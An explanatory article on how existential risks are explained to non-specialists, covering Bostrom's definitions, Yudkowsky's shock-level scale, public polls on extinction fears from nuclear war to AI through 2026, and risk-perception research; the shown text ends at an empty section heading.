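# Explaining existential risks to the general public

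## What does explaining an existential risk to non-specialists involve?

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Researchers who study these risks usually list nuclear war, engineered pandemics (outbreaks of a pathogen that people have deliberately altered or made), asteroid impacts, advanced artificial intelligence and self-replicating nanotechnology. Almost everyone these threats would affect is a non-specialist, someone with no training or prior reading in the risk. Scientists, charities and campaigners have tried to explain the threats to the public, sometimes only to inform people, but often to win support for a policy or to raise money. Some of the threats are already familiar, but others are unlike anything most people have seen and have to be explained from scratch.

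An introduction for newcomers, posted on an online forum in 2011, opens with the story of Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer on duty in an early-warning bunker on the night of 26 September 1983. His screen showed five American missiles on their way. Three weeks earlier, Soviet interceptors had shot down a passenger jet with 269 people aboard, and the Cold War was at one of its tensest points. Petrov correctly judged the alarm false; the satellites had registered reflected light as launches. How much depended on his judgement is disputed, because Russian diplomats have maintained that retaliation would have required confirmation from several sources. Prospect's *How to save humanity from extinction* (2023) also opens with this story. Readers can follow it without preparation because they already have some picture of a missile, a siren and a button.

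The text gives Petrov ten short paragraphs and, a little further on, covers synthetic biology, nanotechnology and AI in one sentence. That sentence passes on a warning from Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, that all three may soon exceed nuclear bombs in power and in the threat they pose to the species. In the magazine essay behind the warning, Joy (2000) recalled that he already thought genetic engineering and nanotechnology had the power to remake the world, but was still taken aback when Ray Kurzweil, an inventor he respected, argued that intelligent robots were a near-term possibility. Even Joy, who had spent his working life in computing, needed more than a sentence to become unsettled; it took that conversation and an advance copy of part of Kurzweil's book.

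One reader of the introduction objected that this passage would lose most of a general audience. Another asked for at least an explanation of why things that copy themselves are more dangerous than things that don't. The complaint is fair, because the text explains every step of a nuclear war, from the false alarm through the counterattack to the burning cities, but doesn't do the same for the other risks. For nanotechnology, it has only a parenthesis, two paragraphs later, about molecular machines that multiply and use up what people need to live. It doesn't explain how synthetic biology or AI would harm anyone.

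The readers then argued about who the text was for. One thought it was for the widest possible public. Another replied that such people think a "hacker" is a kind of criminal (the introduction uses the word to praise the Skype developer Jaan Tallinn) and have confused ideas about the three technologies, or none. One of them then asked whether so short a text could convey the importance of existential risks to this public, perhaps without mentioning exotic technologies, and whether it would change what people gave to charity. The same reader guessed that it could convey the importance but wouldn't change their giving, at least without much more explanation. The other agreed, and added that most people accept the importance of such risks in the abstract but have little idea what the particular risks are. Neither had or claimed to have evidence for these views.

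### Shock levels

In 1999, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on AI, drew up a scale of "future shock levels". The name comes from Alvin Toffler's 1970 book about people overwhelmed by the speed of technological and social change. The scale has been used as shorthand for risks, with nuclear war at level 0, an asteroid strike at level 2, nanotechnology at level 3, and runaway self-improving AI at level 4. *How shocked will you be by the future?* (Hughes, 2011) traces the scale to Yudkowsky's conversations with futurists. He noticed that ideas some groups took calmly were too far-fetched or shocking for others, and sorted the ideas accordingly. The levels were not based on a survey, and nobody had measured how the public reacted to them, so placing asteroids at level 2 classifies the risk without reporting how people respond to it.

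The future shock scale is also easy to misread. In a mailing-list message, *Re: META: How many Transhumanist Moms and Dads?*, Yudkowsky (2000) wrote that the level was supposed to measure what a person could take in stride, not what the person knew about. Someone at level 2 can think about galactic exploration "without turning a hair". He conceded that nearly everyone was instead using the scale for the ideas that fascinate people. *Yudkowsky's scale of future shock levels*, a short notice from the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation, gives a rule of thumb for finding one's own level, which is that the levels below it seem boring and the levels above it look flaky. The notice does not endorse any level as correct, and it adds that careful wording can move people up.

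A later essay, *Shock Levels are Point Estimates*, treats the levels as beliefs about what will happen and finds something odd in them. People's levels mostly rise as they learn more. Yet a rational person who expects to raise an estimate later should raise it now. The essay's explanation is that people picture a single future, the likeliest one, and forget the rest. Suppose an uninformed person gives four technologies (molecular manufacturing, faster-than-light travel, psychic powers and perpetual motion) a 20% chance each within a century. A better-informed person gives them 70%, 8%, 1% and 1%. Both should expect the same number of breakthroughs on average:

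0.20 + 0.20 + 0.20 + 0.20 = 0.70 + 0.08 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.80

If two people each describe only the likeliest future, the uninformed one treats every chance as zero and predicts no change, while the other predicts molecular manufacturing. Commenters answered that the puzzle disappears if the scale measures comfort with an idea, as it originally did, rather than belief in it. Comfort can grow predictably, as when someone who stands near a cliff edge every day expects to fear heights less by the end of the month. A person can also be comfortable discussing a scenario without believing it.

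They were right about the scale, but the arithmetic still matters for public explanation. People who imagine a single future will leave out a danger with a one-in-ten chance just as completely as one with no chance, though the first may be well worth a government's attention. The essay offers only conjecture about whether ordinary people think this way. If they do, someone who says "that won't happen" may be answering honestly, even if they would also grant that it might.

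The scale is at best a rough guide for the purpose the 2011 readers had in mind. An asteroid is not a technology, and the idea of a large rock hitting the Earth is not very shocking. The readers seem to have meant that some threats take more explaining than others, which is plausible. How much more depends on what the audience already knows.

### What makes a risk existential

The standard definition of an existential risk comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) sorts risks by scope (how many people they reach) and intensity (how badly each person suffers), and treats probability separately. Scope may be personal, local or global. Intensity is either "endurable", when the victims can recover or find a way to cope, or "terminal", when they are killed or permanently crippled. For example, a genocide that wipes out a people is local and terminal, while a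 severe worldwide recession is global and endurable. An existential risk is both global and terminal, meaning that the bad outcome "would either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

A global catastrophe is a disaster that kills or harms a large share of humanity but from which humanity could recover. Bostrom calls such disasters "endurable", which he notes does not mean acceptable, and his examples include a world war fought with conventional weapons and a Nazi-style empire that lasts a decade. A nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan would destroy the cities it hit but would not be an existential disaster. An all-out war between Russia and the United States is harder to classify, but Bostrom counts it as an existential risk because nobody can be sure it would leave survivors able to rebuild.

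Public explanations often blur the line between mass death and human extinction. The 2011 introduction states that the world's arsenals could destroy the world several times over, and readers objected to the implication that someone had calculated this. One of them cited a survey from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute in which the median estimate of the chance that nuclear war would kill a billion people this century was ten times the median estimate that it would end the species. Only a handful of the respondents had special knowledge of nuclear war, so the ratio is weak evidence of how likely either outcome is. But it shows that people who think about these risks professionally give the two outcomes very different odds. Someone who has heard only that nuclear war would "destroy the world" cannot tell which outcome is meant.

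The second half of the definition raises a different problem. Bostrom calls sudden extinction a "bang" and considers it easy to understand. His other categories cover futures in which people or their descendants survive but lose nearly everything they could have become, for instance because human development stops permanently. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2013) later described existential risks more simply, as threats to "the entire future of humanity". Introductions for the public tend to cover only sudden extinction. One reader in 2011 complained that such a text might as well say "extinction" and avoid the technical term. The suggestion has some merit because everyone knows the word, but "extinction" leaves out outcomes such as a permanent worldwide tyranny.

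Bostrom also argued that people cannot learn about these risks in the way they usually learn about danger. Societies learned to handle fires, epidemics and car crashes by suffering them repeatedly and adjusting. Nobody can learn from a disaster that leaves no survivors, so precautions have to come before the first one, and people may fail to take the threat seriously "simply because we have never yet witnessed such disasters". He based this 2002 argument on the nature of the risk, without data on what the public thought. It answers a question that one of the 2011 readers asked, and that many non-specialists might also ask: why not deal with new dangers as they arise, as before?

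### Four outcomes

An explanation can succeed in one way without succeeding in others. For example, a woman who has never read about asteroids might see a disaster film and afterwards list an asteroid among the threats that could wipe out humanity. This is **recognition**, because she has heard that the threat is serious. She may still think that the danger lies in the blast and that people on other continents would be safe. If she learns that a large enough impact throws up dust and soot that block sunlight around the world, so that crops fail far from the crater, she has some **understanding** of how the threat would do its harm. She may still give asteroids a much lower **priority** than the price of food and her mother's health. **Action** is a further step, such as writing to her representative about a survey telescope or donating to a group that campaigns for one.

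The steps need not come in that order. She might give because a friend asked her to, without knowing how an impact kills. Or she might understand the risk very well and rank it low because she has learned that large impacts are extremely rare and that Congress has already told NASA to catalogue every near-Earth object a kilometre or more across. Congress acted on this risk even though few voters would put it near the top of a list.

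Polls mostly record whether people recognize a threat and how highly they prioritize it, so a high figure is little evidence that respondents could explain the threat. The guess from 2011 has the same problem. To "convey the importance" of existential risks might mean getting readers to agree that the subject is serious, which requires no trade-off, or getting them to rank it above something else they care about. A confident yes is much easier to defend if it means only that readers agree the subject is serious.

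*Best practices for risk communication from the academic literature*, a review written for organisations that work on existential risk, distinguishes four goals: fostering understanding, changing behaviour, building trust in the institutions that manage a risk, and giving people a fair procedure for arguing about it. It warns against goals as vague as "inform people about AI risk", which do not specify whom to address or what those people should do next. It also warns that information alone often fails, because a dispute that looks technical may be about whether the experts deserve trust or what kind of society people want, and more facts do not settle either question.

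Most of the research the review draws on concerns regulators and doctors, who usually address people able to reduce their own risk, such as smokers who can quit. Even then, the review notes, a perfect vaccination campaign achieves nothing among people who cannot afford the vaccine. Almost everyone is similarly unable to protect themselves from existential risks, because no private precaution prevents extinction. People can take political or charitable action, but it is hard for them to see how it affects the danger. Communication advice that works for smoking may therefore do more to help people understand existential risks than to help them act.

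### Frames and message tests

Explaining a risk involves choosing which aspect to present first, such as its victims, its cause or its remedy. This choice, called a **frame**, affects what readers take the risk to be about. A leaflet on asteroids could start with a ruined harvest, an asteroid that no telescope has spotted, or a spacecraft that can deflect one, and then give the same facts in each case.

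The 2011 introduction has two frames. The first uses the Petrov story, which centres on one man's decision, to draw Tallinn's lesson that individuals and small groups with powerful technology increasingly determine the future. That lesson applies fairly well to a small laboratory that makes a dangerous virus, but less well to a runaway AI, where the worry is that no human decision would still matter. The second frame, near the end, centres on the loss of the future. Here the introduction quotes the philosopher Derek Parfit, who reckoned that the Earth would stay habitable for at least another billion years and that the few thousand years of civilisation so far might be a tiny fraction of the whole. The introduction presents this argument as one that appeals to the small group of people who act by calculation, and gives no reason to think it moves anyone else.

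To find out, researchers run a **message test**, an experiment in which they show different messages to randomly chosen groups and compare the groups' answers or behaviour. To check the guess about exotic technologies, a researcher could write two introductions of equal length, one covering only Petrov and nuclear war and the other also covering nanotechnology and AI. She could then recruit a thousand people with no background in either subject and randomly assign each person to read one of the introductions or an unrelated text. Because the assignment is random, the groups should be alike on average before they read, so a difference afterwards that is too large for chance to explain must come from the texts.

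She would then need a separate measure for each outcome. A list of threats to tick would test recognition. She would have to test understanding by asking readers to explain in their own words how the harm comes about, because people readily say that they understand. Asking them to rank the risk against inflation or health care would show priority. She might measure action by letting participants give away part of their fee, since they can say they intend to donate without giving any money. Researchers have since run their own experiments on giving. Even then, she would have compared only the texts she wrote, on the day people read them. The reader who guessed in 2011 that the public would not change its giving said that it would take a lot more explanation, which two short introductions cannot test.

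## Which threats does the public already think could end humanity?

Nuclear war comes first in most polls about what might wipe out humanity. Climate change usually comes second and a pandemic third, and AI ranks some way below them. Yet when pollsters ask about AI by itself, often more than half of Americans call it a danger to the species. Much of this apparent contradiction comes from how pollsters ask the question.

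### Choosing from a list

YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) asked 1,128 US adult citizens on 14–16 August 2025 which of eleven causes were "the most likely to cause human extinction", allowing them to choose up to three. Nuclear war got 55%, climate change 34%, a pandemic 26%, an asteroid 22%, robots or AI 16%, volcanoes and tsunamis 15%, a religious apocalypse 12%, and the bees dying out 11%. Three per cent chose a zombie apocalypse, which gives some idea of how many people joke or click carelessly.

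YouGov put the same list to 1,101 people on 25–27 September and published the results in *The Rapture* (2025), a poll mostly about religious predictions of the end of the world. Nuclear war had 51%, climate change 35%, a pandemic 26% and an asteroid 25%. AI had 12%, down four points and below volcanoes and a religious apocalypse. That fall is about the most that chance would normally produce between two samples of this size, so it is weak evidence that people had become less worried about AI. Both polls predate the warnings about AI that filled the news in 2026.

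British polls go back further and show how quickly an event can raise the figure for one threat. In YouGov's *Brits agree with Donald Trump* (2016), 38% chose nuclear war, 31% climate change, 27% a pandemic and 26% a meteor. In January 2022, 43% of the 1,747 adults polled by YouGov (2022) chose nuclear war. After Russia invaded Ukraine the next month, YouGov found that this had risen to 61%, while the figures for other causes hardly changed. By 2023 the figure for nuclear war had fallen to 55%, according to the research institute Rethink Priorities (2024).

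The figure for pandemics rose only three points from 2016, to 30% in January 2022, although COVID-19 had killed millions of people in between. The share of Britons who wanted the government to make contingency plans for a pandemic rose more, by 11 points to 84%, according to YouGov. Perhaps people had learned that a pandemic is worth preparing for and also that humanity can survive one, though these figures can't confirm that.

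A poll that gives people a list of threats can't measure concern about threats missing from that list. YouGov's list has no entry for nanotechnology and does not separate engineered pandemics from natural ones. RAND's *U.S. Adults’ Perceptions of Six Possible Global Threats and Hazards* covers AI, asteroids and comets, climate change, nuclear war, severe pandemics and supervolcanoes, but not nanotechnology. It also deals with global catastrophes, a wider category than extinction. Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Americans More Concerned about Threats at Home Than Abroad* used a shorter list of threats to humanity: climate change, nuclear war, a pandemic, AI and an asteroid. People chose nuclear war as the most concerning more often than any other threat on that list.

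### Naming threats without help

People may tick a threat on a list that they would never have thought of themselves. To find out what comes to mind unprompted, Rethink Priorities surveyed 1,452 adults in Great Britain between 31 July and 2 August 2024. It asked them to fill in three blank spaces with the things most likely to lead to human extinction in the next 100 years. Researchers sorted the answers into categories with the help of a language model and checked the sorting by hand.

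Climate change was the most commonly named threat (58%), followed by nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction (42%), pandemics (37%), and asteroids and other cosmic events (25%). Only 9% of people named AI, about as many as named natural disasters. If answers such as "world war" are counted together with nuclear weapons, war comes first at 75%. The Existential Risk Observatory, a campaign group, had asked open questions earlier and found that about 7% of Americans and 11% of Dutch respondents named AI.

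About 17% of people chose AI from YouGov's British list in 2023, compared with 9% who named it in the open survey. The gap is wider as a share of answers, because nearly everyone in the open survey filled all three spaces, while people with the list ticked about two items on average. AI made up about 3% of the answers in the open survey, but 8% or 9% of the ticks. Rethink Priorities suggests two possible reasons. People may not think of AI as a cause of extinction until they see it on a list, and then find it plausible. Or they may think of it but leave it out for fear of looking silly. The survey can't distinguish between these reasons, but the difference matters to anyone explaining the risk, since people in the first group need to hear about the danger, while those in the second mostly need to know that others take it seriously.

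The institute based its categories partly on a pilot study. These categories include man-made pandemics and technology in general but not nanotechnology, so presumably few or no people in the pilot named it.

A limit of three answers also distorts comparisons between groups. In the British survey, voters for Reform UK, a right-wing party, were the likeliest to name AI. Rethink Priorities suspects that, since they seldom name climate change, they simply have a space left to fill. The same may be true of the American list of August 2025, on which 18% of Republicans and 12% of Democrats chose AI. Climate change took up a choice for 56% of the Democrats but only 12% of the Republicans. (Nuclear war divided nobody: 56% of Democrats and 55% of Republicans chose it.)

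### "Most likely", "how likely" and "how concerned"

A ranking of the threats people consider most likely to end humanity does not show whether they expect humanity to die out. Someone who thinks our species will almost certainly survive can still pick nuclear war as the most likely cause of extinction.

In October 2025, YouGov asked 1,770 American adults on behalf of Yahoo News how likely AI was to destroy humanity. Fifty-three per cent answered somewhat or very likely, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), compared with the 16% who picked AI from the August list. The two results are compatible, because a person can think AI is somewhat likely to destroy humanity and still think three other causes are more likely.

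That can't be the whole explanation, because the August percentages add up to 208, or about 2.3 choices for each person who named any cause, so at least a third of those people left a choice unused. Some of the remaining difference probably comes from asking about one threat at a time and offering "somewhat likely" as an answer. In April 2023 YouGov asked 1,000 US adult citizens about nine causes separately, and a quarter said that an alien invasion was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity. Only 2% chose aliens from the list in 2025. In the 2023 poll, 44% said AI was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, but some of them may have had no more conviction than the people who said so about aliens.

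"Somewhat likely" also covers a wide range of odds. When Rethink Priorities asked Americans for the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, the most common answer was around 1% and the median was around 15%. One person might call a 15% chance of extinction "somewhat likely" because it is alarmingly high, while another might call it unlikely because it is well below half.

People's concern about a threat reflects their feelings as well as how likely they think it is. In the 2023 poll, 66% were concerned about nuclear weapons and the same share about world war, followed by a pandemic (53%), climate change (52%), AI (46%), an act of God (42%) and an asteroid (37%). For AI, concern and perceived likelihood were about the same. But while 62% thought an act of God was at least somewhat likely to end humanity, only 42% were concerned about it, perhaps because believers may not dread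 the end they expect. In the September 2025 poll, 9% of Americans said thinking about the end of the world made them excited, and another 22% said it made them equally excited and scared.

Naming a cause can raise concern. In a 2023 survey, YouGov asked how concerned people were about the end of the human race before it mentioned any particular threat, and 43% were at least somewhat concerned. Later in the survey, 66% were at least somewhat concerned about nuclear weapons ending the human race. The second figure shouldn't be higher than the first, because anyone who fears extinction by nuclear weapons fears extinction. YouGov calls this an example of the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of judging a specific event more likely than a general one that includes it. People may also find a nuclear war easier to picture than "the end of the human race."

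Other changes in the questions made little difference. Earlier that April, the firm had asked 20,810 adults how concerned they were that AI would end the human race, after a question that mentioned "profound risks to society and humanity". Critics thought this had primed people to worry. In the second poll, the firm put the extinction question before that one, added eight other threats and let people answer that extinction by AI was impossible. In both polls, 46% were at least somewhat concerned.

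People can also expect a catastrophe without expecting extinction. In November 2025, 46% of Americans thought the US was likely to be in a nuclear war within ten years, according to Yeni Şafak's *Nearly half of Americans fear nuclear war within next decade* (2025). In 2023, only 18% thought the human race was at least somewhat likely to end within a decade. The polls are two years apart, but many Americans seem to expect a nuclear war that humanity survives. Neither figure measures how many Americans know about nuclear winter, the cooling and crop failure that smoke from burning cities could cause.

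### Opinion on AI from 2023 to late 2026

The share of American adults more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023 and was still 52% in June 2026, according to Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026). Between 2023 and 2026, however, concern rose from 45% to 63% among liberal Democrats and fell by 14 points among conservative Republicans. It did not change significantly among the groups in between.

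Liberals are now also more likely than conservatives to worry about AI ending humanity. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about this in 2023. By September 2026, 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives were. Donald Trump has called warnings about AI a "hoax", and some conservatives may have followed his lead. On Pew's broader question, though, Republican concern had already started to fall by 2024.

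Two rounds of polling came out that September, while warnings from inside the AI industry were in the news. Public First, a London research firm working for Politico, polled 2,064 US adults online on 13–15 September. According to Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026), 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one, so 63% saw at least a moderate risk. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) described this as about two-thirds warning of "moderate risk", but most of that group had chosen a higher level of risk.

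In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 73% of Americans were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival (38% very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned). Two weeks later, ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos polled 2,545 adults, and 33% saw a "high risk" of human extinction from the growth of AI, according to ABC's account in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. Democrats were more likely to say so than Republicans, by 40% to 24%.

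An earlier poll produced a lower figure. The online magazine The Argument polled 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June, and 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*).

| Date | Source | What people answered about AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | YouGov | At least somewhat concerned that it will end the human race | 46% |
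| July–August 2024 (Britain) | Rethink Priorities | Named it, unprompted, among three causes of extinction | 9% |
| August 2025 | YouGov | Chose it from a list, up to three choices | 16% |
| October 2025 | SmarterArticles, on Yahoo/YouGov | Somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity | 53% |
| May–June 2026 | Jain, on The Argument's poll | Likely to make humanity extinct | 27% |
| September 2026 | Blaze Media, on Politico/Public First | At least a moderate risk of destroying humanity | 63% |
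| September 2026 | Quinnipiac University Poll | At least somewhat concerned that it could threaten human survival | 73% |
| October 2026 | The Pulse of NH, on ABC/Post/Ipsos | A "high risk" of human extinction | 33% |

A good deal of the variation in the 2026 percentages comes from how the questions were worded. Quinnipiac's figure includes anyone even somewhat concerned that AI *could* threaten survival, while ABC's counts only people who call the risk high. Counting only the Politico respondents who saw a significant risk or near-certainty gives 37%, close to ABC's 33%. Together, the polls suggest that about a third of Americans thought the danger serious in the autumn of 2026, and roughly another third thought there was some danger.

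Measuring how much the September warnings changed people's minds is harder, because it requires asking the same question before and after. Quinnipiac did ask one such question, though it concerns everyday life. *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm them* (Birnbaum, 2026) reports that in March 2026, 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, up 11 points in a year. In September the figure was 53%, so if the warnings had any effect on that judgement, it was too small to see.

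### What people have in mind when they fear AI

Many researchers who warn of extinction worry about loss of control, meaning that people could no longer correct or stop AI systems that act against their intentions. Most of the public accepts this idea when a pollster suggests it. In the Yahoo poll of October 2025, 63% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would become too advanced for humans to control. But when Quinnipiac asked Americans which concerned them more, 52% said humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% said autonomous AI agents. The 73% who are concerned about human survival must therefore include many who are thinking of people, such as terrorists or dictators, using AI to do harm.

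People worry more about ordinary harms from AI than about extinction. In the ABC poll, 73% saw a high risk that AI will hack secure computer systems, 65% that many jobs will disappear, and 62% that people will lose the ability to make their own decisions without AI. Each figure is about twice the one for extinction. In August 2025, 55% of Americans said they understood the issues surrounding AI a great deal or a fair amount, but nobody in that poll had to explain how AI could cause extinction.

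Chapman University's yearly survey of American fears also shows people worrying about politics and money. In April 2026, 52% of 1,221 adults were afraid or very afraid that AI would harm the political process, and 50% that it would hurt the economy. These fears ranked third and seventh. According to Gazzetta's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη μπήκε για πρώτη φορά στους 10 μεγαλύτερους φόβους*, a Greek account of the survey, 2026 was the first year the researchers asked specifically about AI. AI therefore had no earlier rank, although Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026) describes it as climbing the ranks.

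People who use AI are not consistently more or less worried about it than people who don't. In YouGov's 2023 poll, 63% of people who used AI tools at least somewhat often were concerned about AI ending humanity, against 37% of those who never used them. But in the Chapman survey, 46% of weekly users feared harm to politics, against 55% of people who never used AI. The surveys asked about different harms, and people who used AI often in early 2023 were probably an unusual group.

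There is less data from outside the United States. In an online poll of 1,800 Russian adults on 3–6 November 2026, 18% called fears of AI escaping human control definitely justified, 41% called them rather justified, and 31% thought them exaggerated, according to Komsomolskaya Pravda's *Большинство россиян назвали реальной угрозу потери контроля над ИИ* (2026). Older Russians were more worried, with 68% of those over 60 calling the fears justified, compared with 49% of those under 30. In the United States, younger adults were more worried about extinction. In 2023, 60% of Americans under 30 were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 30% of those aged 65 and over.

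### Believing in a threat and ranking it low

The Argument also asked voters in June 2026 to name their two most important issues, and 6% included AI. Exactly a quarter of all voters thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct but did not rank it as an important issue.

Of the 27% of voters who thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, about one in fourteen (2% of all voters) ranked AI among their top two issues. Among everyone else, about one in eighteen did (4% of all voters). The percentages are rounded, which may explain the difference between the two ratios. On these figures, voters who think AI will probably end humanity are hardly any likelier than others to treat it as a leading issue. Most of the few who do rank it highly seem to have other reasons, perhaps jobs or data centres.

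The headline of Jain's report, that these voters "don't care", goes too far. Respondents could pick only two issues, so someone who worries about AI may still have chosen the cost of living and health care. An earlier US poll supports a weaker version of the claim. Elsey and Moss of Rethink Priorities estimated from it that most adults did not actively worry about AI's negative effects.

The Chapman ranking orders fears by how many people have them, and a person can have any number of fears. It therefore can't establish which ones people prioritize, although Marketplace's correspondent called it "a priority list". Fear of AI in politics can rank third in a survey of fears in the same spring that 6% of voters put AI among their top two issues.

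Support for a policy is just as poor a guide to priority, because people can agree with a pollster without giving anything up. In January 2022, 72% of Britons wanted the government to prepare for the bees dying out, though only 16% thought it one of the most likely causes of human extinction. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86% of Americans supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if it slowed development. But that burden fell on the companies, and respondents didn't have to give up a tax cut or a hospital to support the rule.

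Jain thinks the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see it in their own lives. He points out that software engineering and manufacturing, the two industries AI has already affected most, are the only ones where most voters don't oppose a ban on automation. His colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs fears that only a crisis would move AI up voters' list of priorities. British fear of nuclear war jumped after the invasion of Ukraine, which suggests that a crisis can make more people recognize a threat, but the British were choosing causes of extinction, not ranking political issues. The Argument finished its polling three months before the September warnings, so its figures can't show whether those warnings made AI a higher priority.

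## Why are nuclear war and pandemics easy to grasp, and where does that understanding stop?

Nuclear war and pandemics rank near the top in polls about what might end humanity, and most people already know that a nuclear war would first kill through blast and fire, and a pandemic through infection. Other parts of both threats are harder to picture. Smoke from burning cities could cause famine in countries that no bomb had hit, and someone could engineer a disease worse than any that has arisen naturally. A speaker who assumes the audience already understands these threats will leave those parts out.

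### Dread, unfamiliarity and memory

In the 1970s the psychologists Paul Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein, with several colleagues, began asking people to rate hazards like bicycles, pesticides and nuclear power on qualities such as whether people choose to run the risk and whether the harm is immediate or delayed. Many of the ratings rose and fell together, so the researchers could reduce them to two main dimensions. **Dread** is high when people face a hazard against their will and it seems uncontrollable, deadly and able to kill many people at once. **Unfamiliarity** is high when a hazard is new, invisible and slow to show its effects, and when scientists seem to know little about it.

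Slovic summarised this research in *Perception of risk* (1987). Nuclear weapons scored near the top for dread, and DNA research near the top for unfamiliarity. Dread predicted what people wanted done better than unfamiliarity did. The higher a hazard scored for dread, the riskier people judged it and the more strictly they wanted the government to regulate it. Experts' judgements of risk followed the expected number of deaths more closely.

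Both dimensions measure impressions, so someone can rate nuclear war as dreadful and familiar without having heard that smoke could ruin harvests. A hazard's unfamiliarity also has little effect on people who have never heard of it. Nieman Reports' *Understanding Factors of Risk Perception*, a list that Slovic reviewed for journalists, cites West Nile virus, which frightened people in some areas because it was new, uncertain and much discussed. Particulate air pollution frightened them less than scientists thought it should, because it is chronic and few people were aware of it.

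People also judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, which psychologists call **availability**. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks*, illustrates this with the letter R. Most people wrongly guess that more English words start with R than have it as their third letter, because "rope" comes to mind more easily than "park".

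The same habit distorts judgements about death. In a 1978 study that Yudkowsky reviews, Lichtenstein and colleagues found that people thought accidents killed about as many people as disease, though disease killed about 16 times as many. They also thought homicide killed more people than diabetes or stomach cancer. Combs and Slovic compared these errors with the deaths reported in two newspapers and found correlations of 0.85 and 0.89. The coverage may have caused the errors, but editors may also pick the kinds of death that readers already find striking.

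Availability helps explain why nuclear war and pandemics are easy to grasp. Hiroshima and COVID-19 are familiar examples, and the invasion of Ukraine brought nuclear war back into the news. But remembered examples can limit what people expect. Yudkowsky quotes a 1962 study by Kates, who found people on flood plains "very much prisoners of their experience". They treated the worst recent flood as the upper limit of the losses worth worrying about. After dams and levees stopped the small floods, people took fewer precautions, and the rare large floods did enough damage to raise the average yearly loss.

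COVID-19 may similarly limit how severe a pandemic people imagine. If Britons picture the next pandemic as roughly a repeat of the last one, that could explain why their support for planning rose much more than their fear of extinction. However, the pollsters didn't ask how deadly the next one might be.

Bostrom and Yudkowsky both suggest that people may underestimate the risk of extinction because humanity has never experienced it. But floods are quite different from extinction, and the typical odds of extinction by AI that Americans gave Rethink Priorities were higher than many researchers would give. Films and novels may give people the examples of extinction that history lacks.

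### Six threats compared

A threat should be easier to picture if it has a precedent, a visible cause, a human agent, and familiar images. The table compares six threats on these features. Its entries are judgements, not survey results.

| Threat | Precedent | Visible cause | Human agent | Familiar images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Two cities bombed in 1945, but no war between nuclear powers using these weapons | Yes: explosion and fire | Leaders who order a launch | Mushroom clouds, ruined cities |
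| Natural pandemic | Many, including the 1918 influenza and COVID-19 | No, but people see the sick | None at the start | Masks, hospital wards, empty streets |
| Engineered pandemic | No known case on a global scale | No, and the outbreak may look natural | Whoever makes or releases the pathogen | Mostly those of natural pandemics |
| Asteroid impact | The dinosaurs' extinction, long before humans | Yes: a rock in the sky | None | Fireballs and craters from disaster films |
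| Advanced AI | No catastrophe so far | No | Developers, though the fear is that they lose control | Film robots |
| Self-replicating nanotechnology | None, except that living cells copy themselves | No: the machines are too small to see | A designer, then perhaps nobody | Few |

A threat can be easy to grasp even if it has no precedent in human history. An asteroid impact involves one large object, and anyone who has dropped a stone knows roughly what it would do. Engineered pandemics do have a familiar precedent, because people picture them as natural ones. This makes them easy to recognise but hides how they differ.

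Nieman Reports lists human origin among the things that make a hazard more frightening, but a human cause also gives people someone to blame, deter or negotiate with, so they can picture a remedy. With nuclear war, that remedy is familiar enough that people can hold firm opinions about retaliation without knowing much about what a nuclear exchange would do to the world's food supply.

### What people know about nuclear winter

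Paul Ingram, a researcher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, polled 1,500 people in the UK and 1,500 in the US on 25 January 2023, using the online panel Prolific. He asked half of each national sample how much they had seen or heard about nuclear winter, on a sliding scale from "never heard of it" to "know a lot" (Ingram, 2023, *Public awareness of nuclear winter and implications for escalation control*).

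Few people claimed to know much about nuclear winter. In the US, 9.1% said they had a good understanding from the 1980s debate, 7.5% from recent media or culture, and 5.2% from recent academic studies. The British figures were 5.4%, 3.2% and 1.6%. People could choose more than one source, so the percentages can't be added together (ScienceAlert, 2023). The figures would also leave out people who had heard only a little about nuclear winter, so they don't show how many had never heard of it.

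In a statement from the University of Cambridge, Ingram called ideas of nuclear winter "predominantly a lingering cultural memory". If so, people are remembering the first studies, in which scientists predicted twilight at noon and freezing temperatures in summer after a war between the superpowers. Researchers later softened the most extreme predictions. Since 2007 they have also modelled smaller wars, such as one between India and Pakistan, and some have concluded that even these could cause famine around the world.

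Self-ratings are a poor measure of understanding. Ingram also asked people to estimate how many would die from blast and firestorms, from radiation, and from starvation in a large war between the US and Russia, with options ranging from under a million to between one and eight billion. Someone who put starvation far below radiation would be missing the main point of nuclear winter, even if they claimed to know a lot about it. Ingram's report doesn't include the answers, which would have been the poll's best evidence of what people understand.

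### Ingram's experiment on retaliation

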